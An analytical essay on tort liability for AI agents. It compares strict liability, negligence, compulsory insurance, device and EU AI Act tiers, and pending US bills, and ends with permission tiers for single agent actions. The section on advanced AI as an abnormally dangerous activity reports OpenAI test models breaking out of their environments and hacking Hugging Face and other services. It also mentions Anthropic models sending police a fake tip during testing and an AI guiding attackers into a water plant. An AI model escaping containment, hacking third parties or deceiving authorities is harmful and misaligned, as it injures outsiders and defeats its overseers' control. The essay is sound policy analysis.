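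The value of an action is what people would lose if the agent did the job in the next safest way. In a related criticism, *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a law review article, argues that Judge Hand's formula does too little in practice to stop people from driving a large SUV, however carefully, when a compact car would serve. The trip may be very valuable, but using the SUV adds little to that value and much to the danger. Likewise, a dosing instruction may be vital to the patient, but sending it unchecked saves only an hour.

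External benefit is a good reason to allow an action, or to allow more of it. The shoe company could credit its anti-fraud team $4 a run for what shoppers save, just as it might charge the team $4 a run for what sellers lose, and the team would then want all five runs. But the benefit to shoppers doesn't justify dropping the $1 check, which still saves the sellers $6 a run. It also doesn't determine who should pay the sellers. If the company compensated them voluntarily, the sweeps would cost it $20 more a day, and it would still gain $8 over the five runs.

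An operator that counts external benefits in its own favour has a reason to exaggerate them. It should be able to name who gains from the action and produce some evidence of how much, such as the number of shoppers' complaints about fakes before and after the sweeps began. If it can't, it should count the external benefit as zero, which returns the company to three runs.

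## Paying after harm or restricting beforehand

Ann Spano won compensation for her wrecked garage, but nobody had to stop blasting. Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay for it, whereas a permission tier usually determines whether an action may happen at all. An action that deserves strict liability should therefore not be blocked for that reason alone. The shoe company's first three runs each day do $12 of expected harm to honest sellers and still leave society $12 better off. A strictly liable company would do these runs and compensate the sellers, but a rule that blocked the runs for being risky would lose the $12 gain.

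Anyone who wants to restrict an action beforehand has to explain why payment after harm would work badly. The explanation depends on whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. An AI agent has no money to lose in a lawsuit, so its operator has to control it through instructions and permissions. A strictly liable operator can lose money, so it has good reason to restrict its own agent without a regulator writing the tiers. It is harder to decide when someone else, such as a legislature or a marketplace that wants to protect its sellers, should impose them.

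### Payment and consent

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a closely related distinction in a 1972 article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, nobody may take or damage what belongs to another person unless the owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may do so without asking but must pay what a court or other public body decides it is worth. A third kind of rule forbids the transfer even if both sides want it, as with the sale of a kidney.

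Strict liability for blasting is a liability rule, since the contractors never needed Spano's consent. Calabresi and Melamed thought such rules suited accidents, because a driver can't bargain in advance with everyone he might hit. The shoe company likewise can't buy consent beforehand from the sellers affected by its mistaken takedowns, because it doesn't know which takedowns will be mistakes.

An approval step works as a property rule only if the person who approves the action is the one it would affect, as when a customer confirms a payment from her own account. If an employee of the shoe company approves the removal of a stranger's listing, the employee is deciding about the stranger's income, and the stranger still has only a claim for compensation. When the affected person is known, though, an agent can often ask them quickly, for example by messaging a colleague before overwriting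 their file.

Calabresi and Melamed also explained why the law punishes thieves instead of charging them for what they took. If thieves only had to pay the market price, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing. The same reasoning applies to an agent that uses login details nobody gave it. If its operator had to pay only for measurable losses, the operator could in effect buy access that the owner had refused to sell. This is a reason to prohibit such access even when the expected harm is small.

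### Knowledge, lawsuits and running costs

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with direct regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He found the way the two are used in practice broadly sensible. Liability mainly governs ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment require direct constraints.

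Liability works well when the people doing the activity know more than a public authority, because they can act on what they know. For agents, this knowledge is divided. Only the shoe company knows what its fourth run of the day is worth, and a regulator that set the number of runs would be guessing. But a small business that started using an agent last month knows little about how often the model repeats a payment after an unclear error. The developer, or an evaluator that has tested many models, knows much more. Outsiders can therefore write better rules about a model's known weaknesses than about how much a particular business should use it.

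Liability is usually cheaper to run too, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, whereas an approval system must also examine harmless actions. At the wage and speed assumed earlier for reviewers, checking 10,000 actions costs about $830. If only one would have gone wrong, at a cost of $500, the checks cost more than they save. But an automatic limit can block every refund above $50 for almost nothing, so the expense of prior restriction is mostly an objection to human approval.

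The chance of escaping a lawsuit, however, favors restricting beforehand. A seller who wrongly loses $100 of income will rarely hire a lawyer. Suppose one wronged seller in twenty makes a claim. If the shoe company skips its $1 check, each run does $10 of expected harm, but the company expects to pay only 50 cents. With the check, a run costs it $1.20 under strict liability and $1 under negligence. It would therefore skip the check under either rule and do all five runs. The runs would cost the sellers $50 a day and produce $33 of value for the company.

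A court could correct this by awarding twenty times the loss to each seller who wins, but it would have to know that twenty was the right multiple. The marketplace could more simply refuse takedown requests that nobody has checked and limit how many each brand may send. Losses spread over many strangers are therefore a strong reason to restrict an activity beforehand, even if each loss is small.

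### When the injurer cannot pay

An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because that is all it can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care injurers take and how much they engage in the activity. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets uses an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders. A testing programme would cost $80,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%.

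| Expected yearly cost | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $1,000,000 | $580,000 |
| To the firm under strict liability | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| To the firm under negligence | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Testing prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so the firm should do it. Under strict liability, though, the firm would lose at most $10 million in an accident, and halving the chance of one saves it only $50,000, which is less than the testing costs. Under negligence, a firm that tests owes nothing even if the accident happens, so testing saves it the full $100,000 it would otherwise expect to pay, which is more than the testing costs.

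The advantage exists only when the firm has between $8 million and $16 million in assets. With less, it would skip the testing under negligence as well, and with more, it would test under either rule. Shavell proves that, in general, injurers start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, but those with few enough assets take too little care under both.

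Neither rule stops this firm from using the agent when it costs society more than it is worth. If the agent is worth $150,000 a year to the firm, using it is profitable under both rules, although it costs society at least $580,000. Economists usually argue that strict liability leads injurers to choose the right amount of activity, but this argument fails when injurers can't pay for the harm. A licensing authority could refuse permission if it could find out roughly what the agent was worth.

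Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to the largest AI developers, since some possible disasters would bankrupt any of them. In one of his examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes:

| Regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
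| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer always pays the amount in the last column, so it chooses the basic regime. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence liability gives it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. His figures support this for the advanced regime but hardly for the comprehensive one. A developer with the basic regime expects to lose $50 million to liability, so it can save at most that much by convincing a court that it took enough care. This covers the extra $40 million for the advanced regime, but not the extra $190 million for the comprehensive one, which is by far the best for society. Concern for its reputation might make up the difference.

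He also warns that a developer that owes more than it can pay after an accident has little to lose from a second disaster, so it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He thinks negligence liability reduces but does not remove this temptation, and he accepts that no form of liability gives developers enough incentive to prevent harm on this scale.

### Compulsory insurance

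One reply is to make the firm insure against the whole $100 million. An insurer that charged the expected cost of claims would set the premium at $1 million a year without testing and $500,000 with it. The firm would then spend the $80,000 on testing. It would also stop using an agent worth only $150,000, since even the lower premium is more than three times that. Insurance thus restores both advantages of strict liability, and no authority has to know what the agent is worth. This works only under strict liability. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so its premium would be close to zero and it would again ignore the harm that remains despite its care.

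The firm would probably not buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Shavell finds that, for the same reason, even people who dislike risk may rationally go uninsured when their assets are small. A law therefore has to require the policy, and that law is itself a prior restriction because it bars the activity unless the firm is insured.

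Insurance can also make firms less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether a firm tests its agent, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing by testing. Shavell expects insurers to do well where they can easily verify a safety device and badly where safety depends on behaviour. With agents, an insurer can check permission settings and spending limits directly, but it is harder to observe whether a reviewer really reads the requests. The insurer could, however, insist on regular tests with planted mistakes.

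*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, but notes that it would fail in some cases. A terrorist group that used AI to build a weapon could not pay damages and would be unlikely to buy insurance. If an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure failed, it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which could be more than insurers can cover. For such risks, the paper proposes expanding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

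Insurers also depend on their customers having accidents at different times, which is doubtful when thousands of businesses use agents built on the same few models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated the problem with illustrative figures. A single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against its recoverable financial losses. With 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent. When the 256 agents shared one underlying model, it fell only to $782 per agent, because one fault or attack could affect many at once. An insurer that priced agents that share a model as independent would collect about a fifth of what it needed.

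### Harm that money cannot undo

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, also argue that some harms by agents must be prevented, however large the reserve. Banks hold capital against losses because money can replace lost money, but no reserve can retrieve stolen customer records or restore destroyed infrastructure. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the operator has to make it impossible for the agent to cause such harm, for example by never giving it the necessary permissions.

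They prove a version of this claim for a firm that limits its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Let θ be the smallest loss from a catastrophic action, p the chance of one in a session, and t the share of sessions that count as the worst. If p is smaller than t, the average loss in those sessions is at least

θ × p / t

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and t is 1%. More than half of the worst 1% of sessions therefore contain a catastrophe, and the average loss across those sessions is at least about $29,700, far above the firm's limit of $2,500. Better detection and better ways of undoing mistakes can eliminate all other losses, but they can't lower this minimum. In their calculation, the cheapest set of controls that met the firm's limits removed about 99% of the catastrophic risk by prevention, although prevention was the most expensive control per unit.

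Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the proof assumes human review can't stop the catastrophic action, which many operators would dispute. If reviewers stop a share q of these actions, the minimum is multiplied by (1 − q). Catching nine in ten lowers it to about $2,970, still above the limit. And $50,000 is only the smallest catastrophic loss. With the range of losses in their simulation, the average in the worst 1% of sessions is $147,979, so reviewers would have to catch more than 98% of catastrophic actions to get below the limit. In a separate simulation where review did block some of these actions, catastrophes still happened in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a company that runs a million.

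These figures are all illustrative, so they don't show that any real operator must prohibit an action. An operator can use the same method to check whether approval is enough if it can estimate how often the action would go wrong and how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

The argument treats irreversibility too broadly, though. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can recall as an irreversible harm, and the catastrophes in their example are transfers of this kind. But if an agent sends $80,000 of a customer's money to the wrong account, a solvent operator can make up the customer's loss even though the transfer can't be undone. Liability could handle this harm, just as the contractors could pay for Spano's garage. Leaked medical records are different. Courts do award money for injuries like this, and it consoles the victim, but no payment makes the records private again.

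Not every irreversible harm justifies a ban. Society allows driving even though cars kill people, but it doesn't rely on liability alone. Even drivers who have never hurt anyone need licences, must obey speed limits and, in most places, must carry insurance. The case for restriction is strongest when an action could do harm that money can't repair and a delay would do little harm. An agent that waits an hour can still act afterwards, but it can't undo an irreversible mistake.

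### Reasons not to look for risks

Liability can also discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their products are. If a developer's tests reveal a harmful tendency in its model, a victim's lawyer could use the results to help prove causation and use the developer's knowledge of them to seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a record of testing can also help to prove reasonable care, but he thinks companies often have more to lose than to gain from such a record. Lawsuits over toxic chemicals have shown the same pattern. Regulators can at least demand tests or reports from makers of cars and chemicals, and he regards the existing rules for AI developers as weak by comparison.

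Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to be at most a partial solution to this problem, even though the victim would no longer have to prove fault. Evidence of bad conduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become more damaging, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log who uses it and for what. If it publishes the weights and someone uses a copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Liability therefore gives the developer an incentive to choose the riskier release. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a court might find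 the release careless, but strict liability has nothing to offset the advantage of being hard to trace.

Operators have a similar reason not to keep a log of an agent's actions, since victims could use it in court. An operator that expects to lose such cases would rather delete the log after a week, so a duty to keep it has to apply before anyone is hurt.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that lose a lawsuit after failing to investigate the harm or hire independent evaluators, and that directors might have to pay personally after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent experts or officials checking the work. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities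 are now emerging. His proposal restricts developers beforehand, but a duty to investigate need not block any release, and it supplies knowledge that courts, insurers and operators need.

### Two legal systems of tiers

Some laws sort products into tiers before harm occurs. The United States has divided medical devices into three classes since 1976, and the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides AI systems into several tiers.

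| Law | Class | What belongs in it | What the law requires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | I, such as elastic bandages | General controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective | Registration, proper labelling and, for most devices, manufacturing standards |
| US device law | II, such as powered wheelchairs | General controls are not enough, but special controls are | Special controls such as performance standards, and usually proof that the device is equivalent to one already on sale |
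| US device law | III, such as replacement heart valves | Nobody has shown that the lighter controls are enough, and the device sustains life or could pose an unreasonable risk | Approval based on evidence about the device itself |
| EU AI Act | Prohibited | Listed practices, such as social scoring | A ban |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety parts of some regulated products | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment of conformity |
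| EU AI Act | Transparency duties | Systems such as chatbots and makers of deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| EU AI Act | Everything else | Uses outside the other classes, such as spam filters | Almost nothing specific |

The American medical device classes depend on which controls are sufficient. An infusion pump can kill a patient by delivering too much of a drug, but it is in class II because regulators consider special controls adequate. A new kind of device starts in class III by default, and a maker who wants it in a lower class has to show that lighter controls are sufficient.

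Approval can also affect who pays afterwards. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient's artery during a heart procedure. The US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a class III device bars most claims under state law that its design or label was unsafe. The storage rules gave no such protection to the company that kept dynamite near houses. Anyone who designs tiers for agents has to decide whether the operator still owes compensation when an action goes wrong after a regulator has approved that type of action or a customer has clicked "allow".

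The European classes depend mainly on what people use the system for. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while one with the same software and permissions that ranks unpaid invoices is not. A system in a listed field can still fall outside the high-risk class if it only does a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for the most capable ones. For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses the system and declares that it complies, without needing an official's permission.

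The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its original timetable set August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

A class based on use is easy to assign in advance, because a company knows it is building a hiring tool long before it knows how often the tool will fail. But a hiring tool usually stays high-risk even if it becomes much safer. Under the American approach, a medical device can move to a lower class once its makers know how to control its risks. This approach suits agents better, because models and safeguards change often. An operator could start every untested tool in the strictest tier and move it down only when there is evidence that a spending cap,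 a delay or spot checks keep the harm low enough.

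## Whether advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no sign of tampering with public models. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

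*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until nearly a week after the breach, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that several other public services had been hit too, which brought the known total to at least four. The stolen data was fairly harmless, mainly the answers to a test of hacking skill. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) said that, weeks before it, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

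Hugging Face suffered a loss, but its chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Under ordinary negligence law, a third party harmed unintentionally has to prove that somebody was careless. If building or running such models is an abnormally dangerous activity, the third party doesn't have to prove carelessness.

### The case for the category

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argued for strict liability before the breaches. A victim who claims negligence must show that the defendant should have foreseen the danger and guarded against it, but the makers of AI systems admit that they don't fully know what their systems can do or how they reach their conclusions. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show this.

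Henson tests her view on a widely used program that selects patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that using it arguably meets the six factors of the Second Restatement. She recommends dropping the common usage and place factors and revising the test to cover harms that nobody can foresee even with reasonable care.

These changes suggest that AI fits the category of abnormally dangerous activities less well than her conclusion implies. A program's wide use weighs against calling it abnormally dangerous, and a hospital could remove much of the risk by checking the program for racial bias before relying on it. The Third Restatement also requires a *foreseeable* risk, which is a problem for her argument from unpredictability. She could answer that people can foresee that a system will do some harm without foreseeing which harm. That answer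 is more persuasive for an agent capable of hacking in late 2026, after several public break-ins, than it was for a hospital program in 2024.

She also proposes paying for harm through a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the operator of a nuclear plant to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every licensed operator in the country contributes a share, up to a limit. After the worst accidents, the operators also give up their legal defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses. A similar pool for AI would help when a developer can't pay for the harm it does, and it would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But the Act also caps liability, so a developer in such a scheme would still ignore any harm above the cap.

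Gabriel Weil has argued since 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He doubts that negligence law can cover the decision to release a dangerous model. He concedes that calling software development abnormally dangerous would be a large doctrinal step.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, wrote two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. He relies on developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at exploiting security flaws and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. He argues that AI therefore poses a risk to digital infrastructure however careful everyone is, just as dynamite is dangerous even when handled carefully. He would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole loss from either. He also thinks strict liability would spare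 judges and juries from working through the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done.

Others have since moved toward strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September to adopt strict liability for developers. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks lawyers for AI companies and their customers to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if care can't eliminate the risk from agents. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that the companies that expect vast revenues from AI should bear its risks, instead of everyone else.

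The OpenAI case is a doubtful example, though Porcaro calls it "a perfect example". By his description, OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and then overlooked weeks of warnings. That sounds like carelessness, and if reasonable care would have prevented the breaches, they are not evidence of a risk that care can't remove. Judge Posner reasoned this way about the leaking tank car. Judge Moran would reply that even a well-isolated model may sometimes get out. Knowing how often that happens would settle the matter, but none of the advocates gives a figure.

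### Users and sellers

Under the Third Restatement, strict liability falls on whoever carries on the dangerous activity. Courts have usually applied this to the user of a dangerous thing and rarely to its seller. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to treat the marketing of handguns as abnormally dangerous because the danger comes from how people use guns after the sale. Similarly, if blasting cracks a neighbour's wall, the contractor is liable rather than the dynamite manufacturer. Du Pont had to pay for the explosion outside Anchorage because it was storing explosives there.

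If courts treat AI agents the same way, the user counts as the operator and the developer as the seller. Strict liability would then apply to the shoe company that runs a takedown agent, not to the company that trained the model. Most advocates of strict liability want the opposite, because the developer knows far more about the model and can do more to make it safe.

This obstacle does not arise in the summer breaches, because OpenAI was both developer and operator, running its own models on its own tests, like a dynamite maker that blasts in its own quarry. A developer that rents out access to a model on its own servers falls somewhere in between. Unlike a gun maker, which has no further role after the sale, this developer runs every step of the customer's task on its own computers, and it can monitor the model and cut the customer off. A court could reasonably find that such a developer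 is still carrying on the activity. That finding would be much harder to reach for a developer that publishes its model's weights and has no part in what happens next. Strict liability would then be less likely to apply to open-weight releases, even though they are harder to control.

Lawmakers who want sellers to pay have usually turned to product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply it to AI systems. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a similar state bill. It treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and divides liability between developers, distributors and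 deployers according to what each contributed to the harm. Product liability avoids the problem in *Burkett*, but the victim has to prove that the model was defective. If a model does harm once in a million tasks, proving a defect may be as hard as proving carelessness.

### Harm to bodies, property and data

Liability for abnormally dangerous activities has always concerned physical harm, such as broken walls, burnt hay and dead hogs. The Second Restatement covers harm to a "person, land or chattels", and the Third covers physical harm. Henson limits her proposal to injuries of this kind. Porcaro admits that the limit is a problem for his proposal, because AI agents mostly cause financial loss and data theft, though he can imagine courts stretching the doctrine to cover hacks with physical effects.

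Some hacks would cause physical harm. At the hearing, Hawley gave the examples of a crashed hospital emergency room, which could kill people, and a bank whose customers can't get at their money, which is a purely financial harm. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the hearing, adds a case from the security firm Dragos in which an AI model guided attackers into a water plant's control network and tried more than 2,800 logins. If the attackers had poisoned the water, the harm would have been physical, like the harms in the case law.

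Most of what ordinary agents do wrong causes no physical harm. An honest seller who loses $100 of income when the shoe company's agent removes a listing has suffered no physical harm, and neither has a customer whose bank details go to a stranger or a supplier whose payment goes to the wrong account. A deleted file is a less clear case, because it is debatable whether erased data counts as damaged property. Hugging Face lost control of some data and credentials and no doubt spent a lot of staff time on the response, but none of this would qualify as physical harm under the traditional rule.

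The limit exists because a financial loss can spread to an indefinite number of people, and courts are wary of making one defendant pay for all of it. When a bridge closes, for example, every shop on the far side loses a day's trade. This concern has little bearing on Shavell's case for strict liability, in which the harm can be lost income as well as property damage. A judge must follow the limit until a higher court or a legislature changes it, but an operator sorting its agent's actions into tiers need not. Copying the limit would put nearly every payment and every disclosure of private data in the lowest tier.

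### Where the activity begins and ends

It is much harder to tell where ordinary software development ends and the development of dangerous AI begins than to tell whether a contractor is blasting. Ramakrishnan objects that capabilities lie on a continuum, so any line a court drew between dangerous and acceptable models would be hard to defend. A model's skill at finding flaws in software develops from its skill at writing it. Porcaro notes that specialized training in security tasks improves a model's hacking ability but isn't the only source of it, so a developer can't remove that ability just by omitting the training.

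The answer also depends on how broadly a court describes the activity. "Using AI" is as common as driving, but only a handful of companies are "training one of the most capable models in the world," at least until similar capabilities spread. Boston found that judges tend to choose the broad description, which helps defendants.

The doctrine might fit better if the activity were defined more narrowly than the advocates define it, as testing a model's ability to hack, with its safeguards reduced, on computers from which it might reach the internet. Few organisations do this. Whoever runs the test is the user, so *Burkett* is no obstacle. Location matters as it does in traditional cases, since a tester can move the work to an isolated network much as a contractor can keep dynamite away from houses. The fit is still imperfect, because the harm may be financial and because negligence law is enough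 if isolation works reliably. Developers also run these tests to find out how dangerous their models are, and strict liability for accidents during testing would give them one more reason to test less.

### Three proposals

Legislatures can settle by statute whether advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, a question that would otherwise take courts years to decide. Three texts from 2026 show how differently legislatures might settle it.

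The most direct proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, a template that any state could adopt. Section 5 declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and has a model capable of causing a catastrophe. It would have to pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and couldn't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If one company built on another's model, each could be liable for the whole loss. A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. The Act would exempt businesses that merely use the model, along with their customers and cloud providers, from liability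 under it, but other laws would still apply to them.

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service. It covers only hacking, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. 葉 describes a stricter condition for operators, who must have known that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Both state and federal attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy suggested that executives might go to prison.

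A few days earlier, Hawley had described the plan as liability for "reckless" design and "reckless" deployment. As 葉 describes it, the bill is much stricter for developers. Recklessness means ignoring a known danger, but under the bill a company may also be liable for a danger it overlooked if it "should have known" about it. This is the ordinary negligence standard, with criminal penalties attached.

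Representative Lori Trahan released the third text, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), on 7 October as a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate before introducing a proposal. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

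| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Strict liability |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | Hacking by their agents | No reasonable safeguards, when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
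| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators | Hacking by their agents | Knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties from their agents | Liability despite reasonable care |

Liability for the Hugging Face breach would differ under each bill. The breach killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would owe nothing under the ARCH Act unless Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure. The missed warnings would be central under the Hawley-Murphy bill, because they bear on what OpenAI should have known, but they would hardly matter under the CLAIM Act. Only the CLAIM Act might help an honest seller who lost a listing to the shoe company's agent, and the developer would pay even though the shoe company chose to do five runs a day.

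### Thresholds and the harms they leave out

The ARCH Act's thresholds create odd incentives. Suppose a model failure would cause $1.1 billion of property damage. A safeguard that reduced the damage to $900 million would save the public $200 million, but it would save the developer $1.1 billion in liability under the Act, because the accident would fall below the threshold. A second safeguard that prevented the remaining $900 million of damage would save the developer nothing under the Act. Negligence law would still apply below the threshold, but negligence is hard to prove.

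The thresholds are also cumulative, so deaths count toward the 100 if they come from a single developer's models within twelve months, even if they are otherwise unrelated. In the painkiller example, answers do $2 million of good for every $1 million of harm. If that harm is one death per million answers, a model that answered 100 million questions a year would do $200 million of good and lead to 100 deaths. If a court found that the answers had caused those deaths, the developer would reach the threshold and owe $100 million. It could avoid paying by training the model to refuse enough questions to keep deaths below 100.

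A more basic problem is that the Act reserves strict liability for the harms that developers are least able to pay for, yet doesn't require them to carry insurance, the remedy Henson borrowed from the nuclear industry. The Act would also do nothing about small, frequent losses that a developer could easily pay for.

The Institute may not have meant the cutoff to be so sharp. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which summarizes the bill, describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes a catastrophe. The bill's declaration has no such condition and uses the words "within the meaning of the common law". The family of someone killed in an accident with 60 victims couldn't sue under the Act, but it could argue in an ordinary tort case that the legislature had already classified frontier development as ultra-hazardous.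 A court might accept this argument, since the bill preserves other claims. To exclude smaller accidents, legislators would need to redraft the declaration.

### The White House position

The Trump administration opposes new safety rules and prefers to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 29 September AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the administration's new Super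 Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, because it makes creators liable for what they build even if they were careful. Existing law mostly doesn't impose strict liability. The main hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent has acted on its own. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, and product liability requires proof of a defect. Eastland found few precedents on how careful an AI company has to be or how it should share the loss with its customer. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The CLAIM Act is closer to what Bessent described than existing law, which he wants to keep.

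Relying on existing law also leaves judges, mostly in state courts, to decide whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. Ohm defended this at the hearing, saying that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. It is, but it changes slowly. New York's courts took 76 years to reverse their rule on blasting. Victims also need to know whom to sue. For five days after its announcement, Hugging Face didn't know whose agent had broken in. Strict liability wouldn't have given it that information, but a duty to report incidents would have. At the same hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego complained that companies have no obligation to report rogue models.

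### A model, a capability or an outcome

These texts disagree about liability partly because each classifies something different. The ARCH Act sorts models by the computing power used to train them, then accidents by size. The Hawley-Murphy bill sorts agents by whether they can hack. The CLAIM Act covers any harm a developer's agents do to third parties. Henson classifies one use of one program, and Porcaro classifies advanced AI in general.

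Someone designing permission tiers must also choose whether to classify models, capabilities or individual actions, and most of these are useful for only part of the job. The model is known in advance, so an operator can deny an untested one access to payments. But the same model may both look up an order and refund it, and a tier based on the model alone would treat those actions alike. Capabilities are a better guide to which safeguards an agent needs, since an agent that can't hack doesn't have to be kept off other companies' networks to prevent hacking. They are still a poor guide to the risk of a particular action, because an agent that can break into a server also does harmless things like reading the weather forecast.

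Who pays, and how much, should depend on the outcome, such as 100 deaths or a stranger's $500 loss. But nobody can use the outcome to decide whether the software should allow an action, because nobody knows it yet. The second condition in the ARCH Act's definition of a frontier model has this weakness. Under it, a model counts as a frontier model if it is capable of causing a catastrophe, which is very hard to establish until one has happened, although easy afterward.

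## From classifying activities to classifying single actions

Illinois courts settled the rule for blasting in 1877, and that one decision has applied to every blast since. A company whose agents take a million actions a day needs a decision on each one before it happens. People can't make that many decisions, so software makes most of them by following settings that people wrote in advance.

### Rules and standards

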